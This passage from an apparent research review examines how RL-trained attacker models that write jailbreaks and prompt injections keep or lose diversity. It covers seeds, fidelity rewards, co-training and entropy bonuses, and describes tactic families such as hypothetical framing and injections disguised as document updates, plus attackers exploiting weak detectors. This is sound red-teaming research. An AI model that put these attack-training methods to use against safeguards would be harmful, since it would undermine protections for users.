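In a further experiment on unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues tested the fidelity reward and the goal-specific criterion separately. An attacker trained with the criterion but without the fidelity reward ended up close to ordinary RL, even though its input still contained a seed and half of its success score depended on that seed's goal. Attacks were much more diverse when the attacker kept the fidelity reward and lost the criterion instead. On this task, most of the benefit of anchoring came from the fidelity reward.

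Of these studies, this is the cleanest test of how a fidelity reward affects diversity, but it used one run per configuration, and Beutel and colleagues warn that their results varied a lot between runs. The whole effect is unlikely to be luck, because in the three-run results the gap between ordinary RL and the single-step attacker (0.02 against 0.11) is several times the variation between runs. It is less certain how much of that gap is due to the fidelity reward.

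Some of the added diversity may also not be useful. An attacker can increase embedding similarity by reusing words from its seed, whether or not it pursues the same goal. For the seed about stirring up conflict between people, the single-step attacker asked about fictional criminals creating drama between characters in a thriller. The question shares the seed's topic, so its embedding moves towards the seed and away from the other attacks, but an answer would not necessarily give the help that the seed asked for. This may explain how an attacker can keep nearly half the original spread but meet the seeds' goals only 15% of the time.

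Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, removed a goal check from a different kind of attacker, one that plans a whole series of messages leading up to a harmful request. They trained it with GRPO on seeds from AdvBench, with this reward:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{alignment}\times(\text{risk}+\text{detail})$$

All three scores rate the target's last reply from 0 to 1. Risk measures how harmful the reply is, detail how specific it is, and alignment how well it answers the seed's original request. Alignment scores the reply and not the attack, so under the definitions used here it is part of a goal-specific success test. A harmful reply to some other request earns little or nothing.

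Without the alignment score, average success across three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. The attacker got more answers, but fewer of them fulfilled the seed's request. Feng and colleagues then rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals. It learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets always answered, and its real success rate was zero. Feng and colleagues did not measure diversity, so the attacks could have drifted to many topics or all to the same one.

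Even without alignment, Feng and colleagues' attacker still succeeded on the seed's request about half the time, whereas ordinary RL in Beutel and colleagues' experiment never did. This may be partly because Feng and colleagues' attacker was instructed to write a last message that would get the same answer as the original request, and had been through a round of fine-tuning on its own attacks for those seeds before RL began. A seed in the input can evidently keep an attacker working toward the seed's goal for a while, but how long probably depends on the starting model and the length of training.

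The result that fits least well comes from Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*. They combined 200 HarmBench requests with nine disguise techniques to make 1,800 inputs, and gave the attacker a bonus when a judge model found that an attack kept the meaning of its seed. In principle, this is stronger anchoring than Beutel and colleagues used. The full system also penalised attacks that resembled earlier successes, and updated the attacker, defender and judge in turn.

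| Version of the attacker | Diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B (%) | Success against Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| No similarity penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| No co-training | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

The diversity score is one minus the average of self-BLEU and embedding similarity, so 0.004 means the attacks were almost identical. Tan and colleagues report that this attacker kept producing fixed templates. Its attacks worked on the weaker target nearly every time but almost never on the stronger one.

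Two explanations seem plausible. The first is that the attacks lost their variety of goals. Tan and colleagues add the fidelity bonus to the rest of the reward, and their judge sorts replies into unsafe, refusing and helpful without checking for a particular goal, so an attacker could forgo the bonus and still earn the full reward for success. The second is that the goals may have stayed varied while the tactics converged on one long template, in which a short request made little difference to either similarity measure. The diversity score cannot distinguish the two, but both would mean that 1,800 seeds and a fidelity bonus were not enough to keep the attacks varied.

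### What the style reward did to the goals

Beutel and colleagues added the multi-step training because the anchored attacker still relied on a small set of tactics. In their prompt-injection examples, the single-step attacker wrote the same polite request for goal after goal with the new instruction inserted, and its tenth attack on a goal was nearly the same as its first. Yet its attacks were almost as far apart in embedding distance as the untrained model's.

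The style reward raised style distance on unsafe content from 0.31 to 0.48, but success dropped from 89% to 79%. For prompt injection, the gain from 0.56 to 0.62 is smaller than the variation between runs.

It also coincided with a large loss of fidelity on unsafe content, where on-goal success fell from 15% to 3%. The reward's design is a likely explanation. The fidelity term covers only the first attack in a sequence, so only the averaged success score ties later attacks to the goal, and the attacker had already learned to neglect the half of that score that depends on the goal. In the published examples, the tenth attacks were entirely off-topic. The version with ordinary embeddings moved far from its earlier attacks within each sequence, as the reward encouraged, but ended with almost the same question for two unrelated goals.

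Prompt injection didn't have the same problem. The multi-step attackers succeeded 35% and 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the single-step attacker, and an attack counted as a success only if it met the seed's own criterion. So rewarding an attacker for varying its style doesn't have to pull it away from its goals, as long as off-goal attacks get no reward. This is a strong hint rather than a controlled comparison, because the two tasks also differ in other ways, including how harmful the goals are.

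### Crossing goals with examples and disguises

Padmakumar and colleagues used no fidelity reward in their main runs. They relied on scoring questions written for each goal and on inputs that combined a goal with one specific example and one disguise. An input might name malware as the goal, a script that deletes files as the example, and academic research as the disguise. With 100 examples and 20 disguises, one goal can produce up to 2,000 inputs, so a short list of goals was enough to produce the 36,220 inputs used in training.

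The judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each reply, all of which check only the general goal. The attacker could therefore earn full reward while ignoring both its specific example and its disguise. Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks and concluded that it tended to use both.

The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a small safety-trained model. Training used GRPO with five attacks per input, a very light KL penalty (weight 0.001) and no entropy bonus. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output with no readable attack. The version that did best on validation had trained against Gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model that also served as the judge. Its average success rate on the training goals was 85%, up from 33.9% for Qwen3-8B before GRPO training, given the same kind of inputs.

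Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by averaging the embedding similarity over all pairs of successful attacks on each goal. They found that successful attacks from the best trained models were slightly less diverse on average than those from the untrained model, and concluded that RL does not improve diversity by itself. But a slight loss is a good result for an attacker trained with hardly any KL penalty and no diversity reward. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment, ordinary RL eliminated nearly all diversity.

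Both models in this comparison received seeds, so it isolates the effect of training, not seeding. It also includes only successful attacks. The untrained model succeeded on a third of its attempts and the trained one on most, so the trained model's successes probably covered more of the examples, which would make its attacks look more varied even if it used fewer tactics. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse, contrary to the usual trade-off, but with only a few models this could easily be chance.

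The 85% average also reflects a narrower range of harms than the number of goals suggests. The training goals include insults, profanity, toxicity, severe toxicity, bullying, threats and several kinds of slur, and a single abusive reply could satisfy many of them. An attacker with one reliable way to elicit abuse would therefore do well on much of the list. Because a few goals are very different, such as obtaining product keys for Windows 10, success rates for each goal are more informative than the average.

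### Goals missing from the seed list

If training with seeds makes an attacker follow whatever goal it receives, the attacker should also do better on new goals. Padmakumar and colleagues kept several goals out of training, including malware, code that exploits a flaw in web templates, and programs that import nonexistent software packages. Average success on these goals rose from 20.9% to 29.4% for the version with the best validation score. A version trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8%.

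The gain was 51 points on the training goals and between 8 and 17 on the new ones. The scoring also changed, so the gap doesn't measure generalisation alone. On the training goals, a language model scored the results using the same kind of questions that had supplied the reward. The new goals were scored with garak's own detectors, many of which search for fixed text patterns. Such a detector could miss malware written in a language it had no pattern for, or count harmless code as a success.

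Both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero on a few new goals, which is not visible in the averages. They failed because the generated inputs had changed the goal. For example, one detector checked for an image link that leaked data, but the inputs did not make clear that the link had to be an image. The attacker faithfully pursued a related goal and got no credit. A fidelity reward would not fix this weakness of machine-written seeds, because the seed itself was wrong.

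Three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker starts to overfit to its training goals after the first pass.

OpenAI later assigned goals on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier trained attackers, including Beutel and colleagues', as having narrow goals and few environments. For each attempt, its training program picks a realistic task, a place to insert the attack, and a goal that fits the task, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The reward is specific to that environment, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. The paper reports that the attacker generalises to new goals and environments, and that it found more working attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios from a prompt-injection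 competition.

This is encouraging for assigning a goal and rewarding only success at it, but it is weak evidence about seeds in particular. Wallace and colleagues also trained against many defenders at once, let the attacker test its drafts on the defender, and used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest RL runs. They also say an attacker should be able to vary its style even for the same goal, and they don't treat assigned goals as enough to ensure this.

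### Adding a diversity reward to a seeded attacker

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to recover the diversity lost in training. They had the untrained Qwen3-8B write attacks for all the training inputs and used those attacks as a reference set. The trained attacker then received a second, equally weighted reward for keeping its average similarity to the reference attacks low.

This worked well with Qwen3-8B as the target and judge and a single pass through the data. Success on the training goals fell slightly, success on new goals rose, and the successful attacks were even more diverse than the untrained model's. With Gemma-3-12b-it as the target and judge and three passes, training failed altogether, and success on the training goals dropped very low. Without the extra reward, this configuration had performed best.

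The two configurations differ in target, judge and length of training, so comparing them does not show what caused the failure. Padmakumar and colleagues call it inexplicable and suggest that further tuning might fix it. The reward measures how far attacks are from the reference set, not from one another, so an attacker could satisfy it by making all its attacks unusual in the same way. Nonsense can also earn the reward because it is unlike the references. With equal weights on success and distance from the references, an attacker that rarely succeeds may gain more from increasing that distance than from learning to succeed.

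They ran each experiment only once because they lacked the computing power to repeat it. Small differences in most of the comparisons should therefore be ignored, including the slight loss of diversity. The diversity reward succeeded once and failed once, which could be due to the different configurations or to chance.

### Removing only the seed

The evidence that seeds themselves preserve coverage is indirect, because none of these studies trained the same attacker with and without seeds while keeping everything else fixed. Beutel and colleagues' baselines changed the reward and apparently kept the seeds. Feng and colleagues removed the alignment score, and Tan and colleagues removed the similarity penalty and the co-training.

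A practical reason for the gap is that removing the seed also removes the goal that a goal-specific judge would check for, so the judge has to change too. Only a test with a general judge could isolate the seed's effect. The results of ordinary RL in Beutel and colleagues' experiment suggest that in such a test the attacker would probably collapse with or without seeds.

Changing the number of goals would be more revealing. Researchers could train the same attacker on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 distinct goals, keeping the type of judge and total number of attacks fixed, and repeat each run several times. If seeds preserve variety, the attacks should become more spread out as the list of goals grows, up to the limit set by the list.

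Padmakumar and colleagues' early experiments come closest to this. Before training on many goals, they trained separate attackers for three goals: malware, data leaks through image links, and control codes that change how a terminal behaves. These attackers wrote simpler attacks and exploited flaws in the reward more often. Some copied an example from their input. The malware attacker learned to make a vague request for a security-related script, which was enough because the detector only checked whether the reply contained code.

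The later attacker, trained on many goals, showed little of this. But the single-goal attackers also had seeds with varied examples and disguises, so varied seeds alone did not prevent the shortcuts. Between the two stages, Padmakumar and colleagues also rewrote the inputs and replaced the pattern-matching detectors with a language-model judge. They credit the improvement to the detailed inputs and varied judging questions. For the malware attacker, the judge seems the more likely explanation, because a judge checking whether the code was malicious would have given much less reward to a vague request for a script, regardless of how many goals were used in training.

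## Does anchoring keep tactics varied for the same goal?

Anchoring doesn't seem to keep tactics varied for the same goal. An attacker with assigned goals can learn to succeed at all of them while its ways of asking grow more alike. The most direct evidence comes from Tava, who sampled several attacks on each goal after every update and measured how much they differed. Liu and colleagues seem to report the opposite, with attacks becoming slightly more varied during training, provided the defender was training too.

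### Twenty-four updates on the same 96 goals

Tava wanted to reproduce the collapse that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each round, GRPO updated the attacker twice, using sixteen new attacks per goal for 96 goals each time. The defender then trained on up to 64 of the attacks that had just worked, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. It also trained on up to 32 harmless requests so that it would keep answering them. Each of the three runs lasted twelve rounds and included 24 attacker updates, 12 defender updates and 36,864 attacks.

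The seeds and the judge fixed the goal but not the tactic, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model was light, with a weight of 0.005.

An attacker can also become repetitive because its training has broken down, so Tava took precautions. Each update had a limited number of steps and started with a low learning rate. The loss clipped large changes in the attacker's word probabilities and divided by a constant instead of by each output's length, which can push GRPO towards longer outputs. A rule set in advance would have stopped any run whose attacks became mostly invalid or stopped working. No run triggered this rule, so the attackers that narrowed were still working.

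### Attack diversity retention

For evaluation, Tava used 26 AdvBench goals that were not in the training panel. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each. For goal $b$ after update $u$, let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of valid attacks on that goal. *Attack diversity retention* (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

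$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that attacks on the same goal are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread is gone. Because every distance is between two attacks on the same goal, a varied list of goals can't inflate the score.

Success on these goals was measured against the original defender, so the score reflects only the attacker's progress. First-attempt success is the share of the 26 goals on which the first of the eight attacks worked, so each goal counts for almost four percentage points.

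Before training, Tava decided what would count as a loss of diversity. ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and first-attempt success had to be at least ten points above its starting level, which was 4% in the first run and zero in the others. There were also limits on invalid attacks and on the defender's refusals of harmless requests. These are the results of the three planned checks:

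| Run | Round | ADR (95% interval) | ADR matched for length | First-attempt success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 | 42 |
| | 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.755 | 92 |
| | 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 85 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 | 4 |
| | 8 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 | 38 |
| | 12 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 58 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 | 35 |
| | 8 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 | 58 |
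| | 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 77 |

All three runs met the criterion at round 12 and not before, though the first run missed it by only 0.004 at round 8. By round 12, the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. At the last regular measurement, attacks were closer together than the untrained attacker's on at least 22 of the 25 goals that allowed a comparison. Attacks on the 96 training goals lost a similar share of their initial spread, 31% to 34%.

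Diversity didn't fall steadily. In the first run, ADR jumped to 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates, and in the third it started at about 1 and then declined. A possible reason is that an attacker switching from one tactic to another has to use a mixture of the two along the way. If it starts by using one tactic 90% of the time and a second 10%, its tactics have an entropy of 0.47 bits. As training shifts it towards the second tactic, entropy rises to 1 bit at an even split, then falls back to 0.47 when the second tactic reaches 90%. However, this explanation fits the timing of the second run poorly, because diversity peaked at update 2 and the tactic that was eventually used most didn't take a lasting lead until update 17.

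Whatever the cause, an early measurement can be misleading. Someone who stopped the first run after round 4 would have seen an attacker that succeeded ten times as often as it did at the start, with slightly more varied attacks.

### Longer attacks look more alike

The attacks also grew longer, which affects ADR. Even before training, long attacks were closer to each other in embedding space than short ones were. The average distance was between 0.24 and 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and about 0.20 for the longest third. This may be because two long texts on the same subject share more content, whatever tactics they use.

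By the end, attacks in the three runs were 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length. The untrained attackers' average distance was about 0.23 over all pairs, so if training had only moved every pair into the longest third, without changing tactics, ADR would have fallen to roughly 0.88. That drop would be about a third of the measured loss.

Tava therefore added a second, unplanned measure. It sorts pairs of attacks into three bands by average length (under 184 characters, 184 to 244, and longer) and compares the trained and untrained attackers within each band. The final values are 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of roughly 30%. The confidence intervals all lie below 1, but each extends above 0.75. It therefore seems clear that some diversity was lost beyond the effect of length, but the loss may not exceed a quarter.

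The matching is incomplete because the longest band has no upper limit. In the first and third runs, at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs were in that band from update 11 onward, so attacks of more than 400 characters were often compared with attacks of about 250. The true loss might be smaller still. But length can't be the main explanation in the second run, where attacks grew by only 16% and the final ADR was the lowest of the runs on both measures.

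The matched values also change when the loss appears to have happened. In the third run, matched ADR was still 0.99 at round 8, when first-attempt success had reached 58%, so length could account for nearly all of the apparent narrowing up to that point. The real drop came in the last four rounds, as success rose another 19 points. The second run shows a milder version of the same pattern. If this holds in more runs, stopping early would be an easy way to get a fairly strong attacker that still varies its tactics. The first run is less encouraging because most of its loss had happened by round 8.

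### The spread of hypothetical framing

To find out which tactics the attackers were converging on, Tava compared the embedding of each successful attack with short descriptions of seven families of tactics and labeled the attack with the nearest family. One family, hypothetical framing, covers fiction, thought experiments and other imagined situations. Another, contextual manipulation, covers attacks that surround the request with a harmless-looking backstory.

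| Family | Untrained attacker (%) | First three updates (%) | Last three updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 0 | 14 | 63 |
| Change of format | 65 | 53 | 16 |
| Overriding earlier instructions | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| Contextual manipulation | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Role play | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claims of authority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first column covers only 20 successes, compared with 5,616 in the last. Length doesn't explain this shift. Late successes with hypothetical framing were about as long as the others, and that family's share rose from 11–16% to 62–70% within every length band. The labels are crude, because an attack that combines two tactics gets only one label. The same embedding model also assigns the labels and measures ADR, so the two results are not independent.

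The mix of tactics also differed widely between runs, which the pooled figures don't show. At the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third, where contextual manipulation accounted for another 30%. The *effective number of tactics* measures how varied each mix is. It equals $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the mix in bits, and is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. It was about two for the first run and about four for the third.

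Yet both runs finished with an ADR of 0.63, so an attacker that regularly used four tactics was just as repetitive within each goal as one that used two. One explanation is that the third attacker had come to use mostly one tactic for each goal, but a different one from goal to goal. The other is that embedding distance mostly reflects something besides tactics, such as the vocabulary of the request. Tava reports the mix of tactics for all goals together, but we would need the mix within each goal to tell these explanations apart.

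### How far three runs can be trusted

All three runs used the same training method, and none had a fixed defender or an attacker without seeds for comparison. The results show that assigned goals and a goal-specific judge weren't enough to preserve the variety of tactics. Without comparison runs, we can't tell whether the attacker would have narrowed more without those goals and that judge, or which part of the training caused the narrowing.

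Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results. The budget was a factor, but the decision came after update 22, when all three confidence intervals happened to be below 0.75. Diversity could rebound, as it did in the first run, where ADR rose from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18, so the final figures may exaggerate the loss. The final check used a new sample of attacks, but it adds little independent evidence because 47% to 74% of its texts had already appeared in the previous sample. Still, ADR typically changed by only 0.04 to 0.06 between updates. Stopping at a low point could lower the final values by several hundredths, but it could hardly produce a drop of more than a third in all three runs.

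One classifier supplied both the reward and the success rates, which is another weakness. If it tends to count stories with little usable information as harmful replies, hypothetical framing could have spread because of that error. Tava acknowledges this possibility, and no one checked the judgements or the tactic labels by hand. A biased classifier could change which tactic dominates, but the attacks would still have become more alike.

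### A fixed target and 13,000 seeds

Liu and colleagues used far more seeds. They took 26,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the rest went straight to the defender. Before writing an attack, the attacker reasons in text that the defender never sees, and the defender also reasons privately before it replies. The attacker wins on a harmful request if the defender complies, and on a harmless one if the defender refuses. The attacker also receives the bonus for keeping the seed's harmful or harmless label.

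An attacker trained alone against a fixed target converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even from seeds with very different meanings. GPT-4o then sorted about 250 late attacks from this attacker, and as many from one trained together with its target, into 35 known tactics. One tactic, placing the request in a detailed context, accounted for 86% of the attacks on the fixed target, while the co-trained attacker's most common tactic accounted for 30%. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the first attacker and 4.6 for the second. In the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, co-training also increased diversity by 17.8% on a measure based on sentence embeddings.

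The fidelity bonus did little to keep the attacker close to its seeds when the target was fixed. In the 2025 version of the paper, the share of attacks that kept their seed's label fell to about 50%. Half the seeds were harmless, so an attacker that ignored its seed and always wrote a harmful request would also match the label half the time.

The reward helps explain this. Suppose each reward or penalty is worth one point. On a harmless seed, a faithful attack that gets a helpful answer loses one point because the answer is harmless and another because the target didn't refuse. It gains one for fidelity, for a total of −1. An attacker that turns the seed into a harmful request and gets a harmful answer gains two points and loses one for fidelity, for a total of +1. Drifting therefore scores higher whenever the target is easy to exploit. Liu and colleagues started these runs from a Llama model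 without its usual refusals, which gave harmful replies to 99% of WildJailbreak's adversarial harmful prompts. If this model was also the fixed target, as seems likely, drifting would almost always have scored higher. On harmful seeds, the attacker could write about disinformation every time and still get the bonus.

Co-training changes these incentives. Once the defender refuses most harmful requests, an attacker that turns a harmless seed into a harmful one loses all three points. A faithful attack loses one point at worst and gains one if the defender needlessly refuses. So part of the extra diversity under co-training may come from attackers following their seeds more closely, which would broaden the range of goals without making the tactics for any one goal more varied.

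### Does co-training protect diversity?

The two results are less contradictory than they look, partly because they use different baselines. The 17.8% gain compares the co-trained attacker with one trained against a fixed target. Liu and colleagues also compared the co-trained attacker with the untrained model and found a gain of only 4.1%, from 0.832 to 0.866 on their diversity score. If both comparisons use the same scale, the attacker trained against a fixed target would score about 0.735, or 12% below the untrained model. Most of the advantage of co-training would then come from avoiding this loss of diversity. Tava compared co-trained attackers only with untrained ones, so training against a fixed defender might have reduced ADR even more.

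That still leaves a gain of 4% in one case and a loss of more than a third in the other, both relative to an untrained attacker. The difference in what they measured probably matters most. Liu and colleagues' training algorithm needs only one attack per seed, and their map of the attacks uses 1,000 different seeds. No two attacks in the map share a seed, so the score can't detect a loss of variety within each seed. Their tactic counts have the same limitation because they pool attacks on many different requests. ADR uses only pairs of attacks that share a goal. Sampling eight attacks per seed from Liu and colleagues' trained attackers and calculating ADR would take little compute and would show whether those attackers narrowed too.

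Tava's third run ended at an effective number of about four tactics, close to the 4.6 of Liu and colleagues' co-trained attacker, and the first run ended at about two, close to the 1.9 they found with a fixed target. The comparison is loose because Tava used seven families and counted only successful attacks, while Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose from 35 tactics and label failures as well. Even so, Tava's three co-trained runs, which differed only in their random seeds, spanned most of the gap that Liu and colleagues attribute to co-training. Liu and colleagues sampled tactics from only a few checkpoints, so some of their gap could be chance.

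Hidden reasoning may matter as much for diversity as co-training. Liu and colleagues also co-trained an attacker without hidden reasoning, and in the 2025 paper it was the least diverse of all, below even the attacker with a fixed target. That result is hard to reconcile with their later claim that co-evolution, rather than any particular ingredient, drives the diversity. Tava's setup has no separate reasoning step, so it most resembles the version that did worst. Reasoning could help because it differs with each sample and the attack follows from it, so it acts as a second seed that can suggest a different tactic. But RL could also narrow the reasoning, and Liu and colleagues trained for only 200 steps.

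Sharing weights between the attacker and defender seems less likely to explain the diversity. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same game but trained separate add-ons for the two roles on top of a frozen model ("anchored" in the method's name refers to that frozen model, not to seeds). Attacks trained this way shared less wording than those from the shared model at all three model sizes, and embedding similarity was about the same. If sharing weights protected diversity, separating the roles should have made the attacks more alike.

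The defender's strength is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues' defender ended up giving harmless replies almost every time, so any tactic that became common soon stopped working. Tava's defender fell further behind as training went on, and the attacker's median success rate against its current version rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Each round gave the defender at most 64 successful attacks to learn from, out of more than 3,000 attempts. Hypothetical framing kept working, so training gave the attacker no incentive to drop it, much as in training against a fixed target.

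But a strong defender doesn't guarantee variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues' defender became much safer during co-training, and their attacker still narrowed to a few framings. An attacker can also respond to a better defender by switching from one dominant tactic to the next. The defender then gets varied training over time, but the attacker is repetitive at any given point. Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against many defenders at once so that it would learn to probe each one for its own weaknesses instead of overfitting to one defender. If the defenders have different weaknesses, this setup rewards the attacker for keeping several tactics in use at once.

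## Do entropy bonuses preserve diversity better than seeds?

Entropy bonuses probably don't preserve diversity better than seeds. Seeds keep attacks spread across goals, while an entropy bonus makes the attacker's choice of words more random, whatever the goal. In the one controlled test on seeded attackers, a bonus made wording clearly more varied and tactics slightly more so, and success fell by ten percentage points. In another experiment, where the target resisted nearly every attack, a bonus raised success greatly, but nobody measured how diverse those attacks were.

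### What the bonus rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it draws each from a probability distribution $p$ over its whole vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution at position $t$ is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p(v)\ln p(v)$$

This is the same measure of variety as before, but in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) because it uses the natural logarithm. *Token entropy* usually means the average of $H_t$ over all positions. An entropy bonus adds this average, times a coefficient $c$, to the training objective, which rewards the attacker for spreading probability across more tokens.

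This works well for a robot or a game with a few possible actions. A language model chooses from over a hundred thousand tokens, and at most positions only a handful make sense. Suppose a model gives 90% to one sensible token and spreads the other 10% evenly over 150,000 others. Its entropy is 1.52 nats. If it chose evenly among four sensible tokens, each opening a different tactic, the entropy would be only $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The bonus is therefore larger for a little noise than for a real choice of tactic. *TRE* (2026) describes the same shift of probability to a long tail of invalid tokens.

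The leak makes the coefficient hard to set. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with $c=0.005$. By step 40 its entropy had exploded and it was writing mostly meaningless text. Entropy did not explode with $c=0.001$. They suggest that an odd token makes the next one harder to predict, so uncertainty builds up.

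An entropy bonus can raise a model's accuracy while reducing its coverage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus a bonus of 0.01, using the best checkpoint from each run. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the bonus raised single-try accuracy from 26.7% to 31.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 tries fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. Accuracy rose and coverage fell on all four benchmarks where they measured both. The figures are noisy (for the model with the bonus, the reported success rate for 16 tries is lower than for 8), but there is no sign in them that random tokens led to a wider range of solutions.

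### The two halves of the KL penalty

Most attackers already have a weak entropy bonus inside their KL penalty. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, split the penalty into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the attacker's entropy with a minus sign, so reducing the penalty encourages varied attacks. The second term, the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ over the attacker's attacks, and it is large when the starting model would rarely write those attacks. Yin and colleagues argue that the first term helps red-teaming and the second hinders it, because the starting model is a general-purpose assistant that contains little information about effective attacks.

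How much the penalty hinders rare tactics depends heavily on its weight. Suppose the starting model writes a certain attack once in a million attempts, and this attack always works while everything else fails. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the ideal distribution multiplies the attack's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises its share of the optimal mix to only 2%. With $\beta=0.05$, its share is 99.8%. So a strong penalty can suppress a rare tactic, as Yin and colleagues say, but a somewhat weaker one lets it take over. In practice, attackers have narrowed at weights as different as 0.1, used by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and 0.005, used by Tava.

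The cross-entropy term also keeps attacks readable. Without it, the penalty becomes a pure entropy bonus, which is the same as a KL penalty towards a model that picks every token uniformly at random. Sinha and colleagues likewise treat entropy regularisation as the special case of a uniform reference model. Since nearly all token strings are gibberish, an attacker that rarely earns any reward would drift towards gibberish.

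### A bonus for targets that rarely fail

Yin and colleagues dropped the KL penalty anyway and put two limits on the bonus. It applies only while token entropy is below a cap of 0.5 nats, and its coefficient depends on how the attacker is doing:

$$c(\bar r)=c_{\text{base}}+(c_{\text{max}}-c_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\quad\text{if }\bar r<\tau,\qquad c(\bar r)=c_{\text{base}}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

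Here $\bar r$ is the current average reward, $\tau$ is 0.5, and the coefficient ranges from 0.001 to 0.01. The coefficient is 0.0082 when 10% of attacks succeed and stays at 0.001 once half succeed. A second mechanism multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five when successes are rare.

The task was prompt injection. The attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly targeted Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attacker trained on 100 question-answering cases, writing fifteen attacks per case in each pass, and Yin and colleagues tested it on thirteen benchmarks.

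| Version | Average success per attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with the KL penalty | 5 |
| Extra weight for rare successes, no bonus | 9 |
| Bonus, no extra weight | 57 |
| Both | 87 |

The second and fourth rows are the best comparison because they appear to differ only in the bonus. The gap between them is so large that the bonus clearly mattered. Yin and colleagues explain that an attacker facing a strong defence sees very few successes, copies them, and stops exploring before it finds an attack that works reliably. The judge seems sound, since it agreed with human annotators on 98% of 200 cases.

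The bonus was fairly easy to tune here, since success was 75% with a cap of 0.2 and 78% with a cap of 1.0. The extra weight for successes was much harder to tune, and raising its maximum from five to ten cut success to 20%. Yin and colleagues also tried DAPO's rule of discarding groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and success was 14%. Early in training, every attempt failed in almost every group, so the rule left the attacker little to learn from.

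None of these results measure diversity. Yin and colleagues plotted token entropy during training, which stayed up with the bonus and collapsed without it, but they did not compare the attacks with one another. The setup also left little room for varied tactics. On the thirteen benchmarks, the attacker was instructed to disguise the injected task as an official update to the document. They published six attacks from one test case, each aimed at a different defence, and five include a claim of some recent change or revision. The bonus may therefore have helped the attacker find wording that makes one assigned tactic work. That would be useful to a tester, but it isn't the kind of diversity an attacker loses when it collapses.

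More varied training cases helped further. When Yin and colleagues added 100 cases from each of two other datasets, success per attack rose from 87% to 99%. In a test on agents that use tools, adding tasks from a second benchmark raised success against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%. These additions also gave the attackers more cases overall, so quantity may explain part of the gains.

### Three attackers with the same goals

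Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how entropy control affects attack diversity. They trained three copies of a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1 for 200 steps each. All three copies had the same rewards, including the score for staying faithful to the goal, and received goals from AdvBench. The copies differed only in how training controlled entropy.

The first attacker had no entropy control. The second had an adaptive entropy bonus modelled on the one used by Yin and colleagues. This bonus applied only to the first five tokens of each attack, on the theory that the opening determines the tactic. Its cap was 2.0 nats, and its coefficient could rise to 0.1.

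The third used Xu and colleagues' on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which has no bonus. Reinforcing a token that was already likely makes the model more certain, while reinforcing an unlikely one makes it less certain. OPEFO estimates this effect for every token in a batch and adds up the expected increases in entropy, $I$, and the expected decreases, $D$. It then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

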